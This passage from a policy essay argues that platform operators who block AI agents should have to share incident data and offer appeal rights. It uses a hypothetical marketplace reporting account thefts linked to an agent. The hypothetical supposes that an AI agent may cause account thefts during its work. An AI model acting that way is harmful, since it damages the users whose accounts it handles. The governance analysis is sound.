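Incident data would make an operator's safety claims testable. Suppose one marketplace blocks an agent after 30 account thefts in 10,000 sessions, while five others report a total of 10 thefts in 100,000 sessions with the same agent. The first marketplace's rate is 30 times as high. That marketplace may have attracted a particular attacker or blamed the agent for thefts that had another cause. Either way, a regulator would know what to investigate, and if the agent was at fault, the other marketplaces would get a warning.

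Operators could misuse the data in shared incident reports to study a competitor's business, so the reports should go to a neutral body that publishes only what others need to protect themselves. Companies might also report fewer incidents if each report could lead to a lawsuit.

Neither dispute has tested appeal rights or a duty to share incident data. Both requirements would cost money to meet, so it would be unreasonable to expect them from the volunteer who cleaned up DSEWiki. The case for imposing them is strongest when an operator controls an important route to customers and also offers its own agent, as Meta does on WhatsApp.
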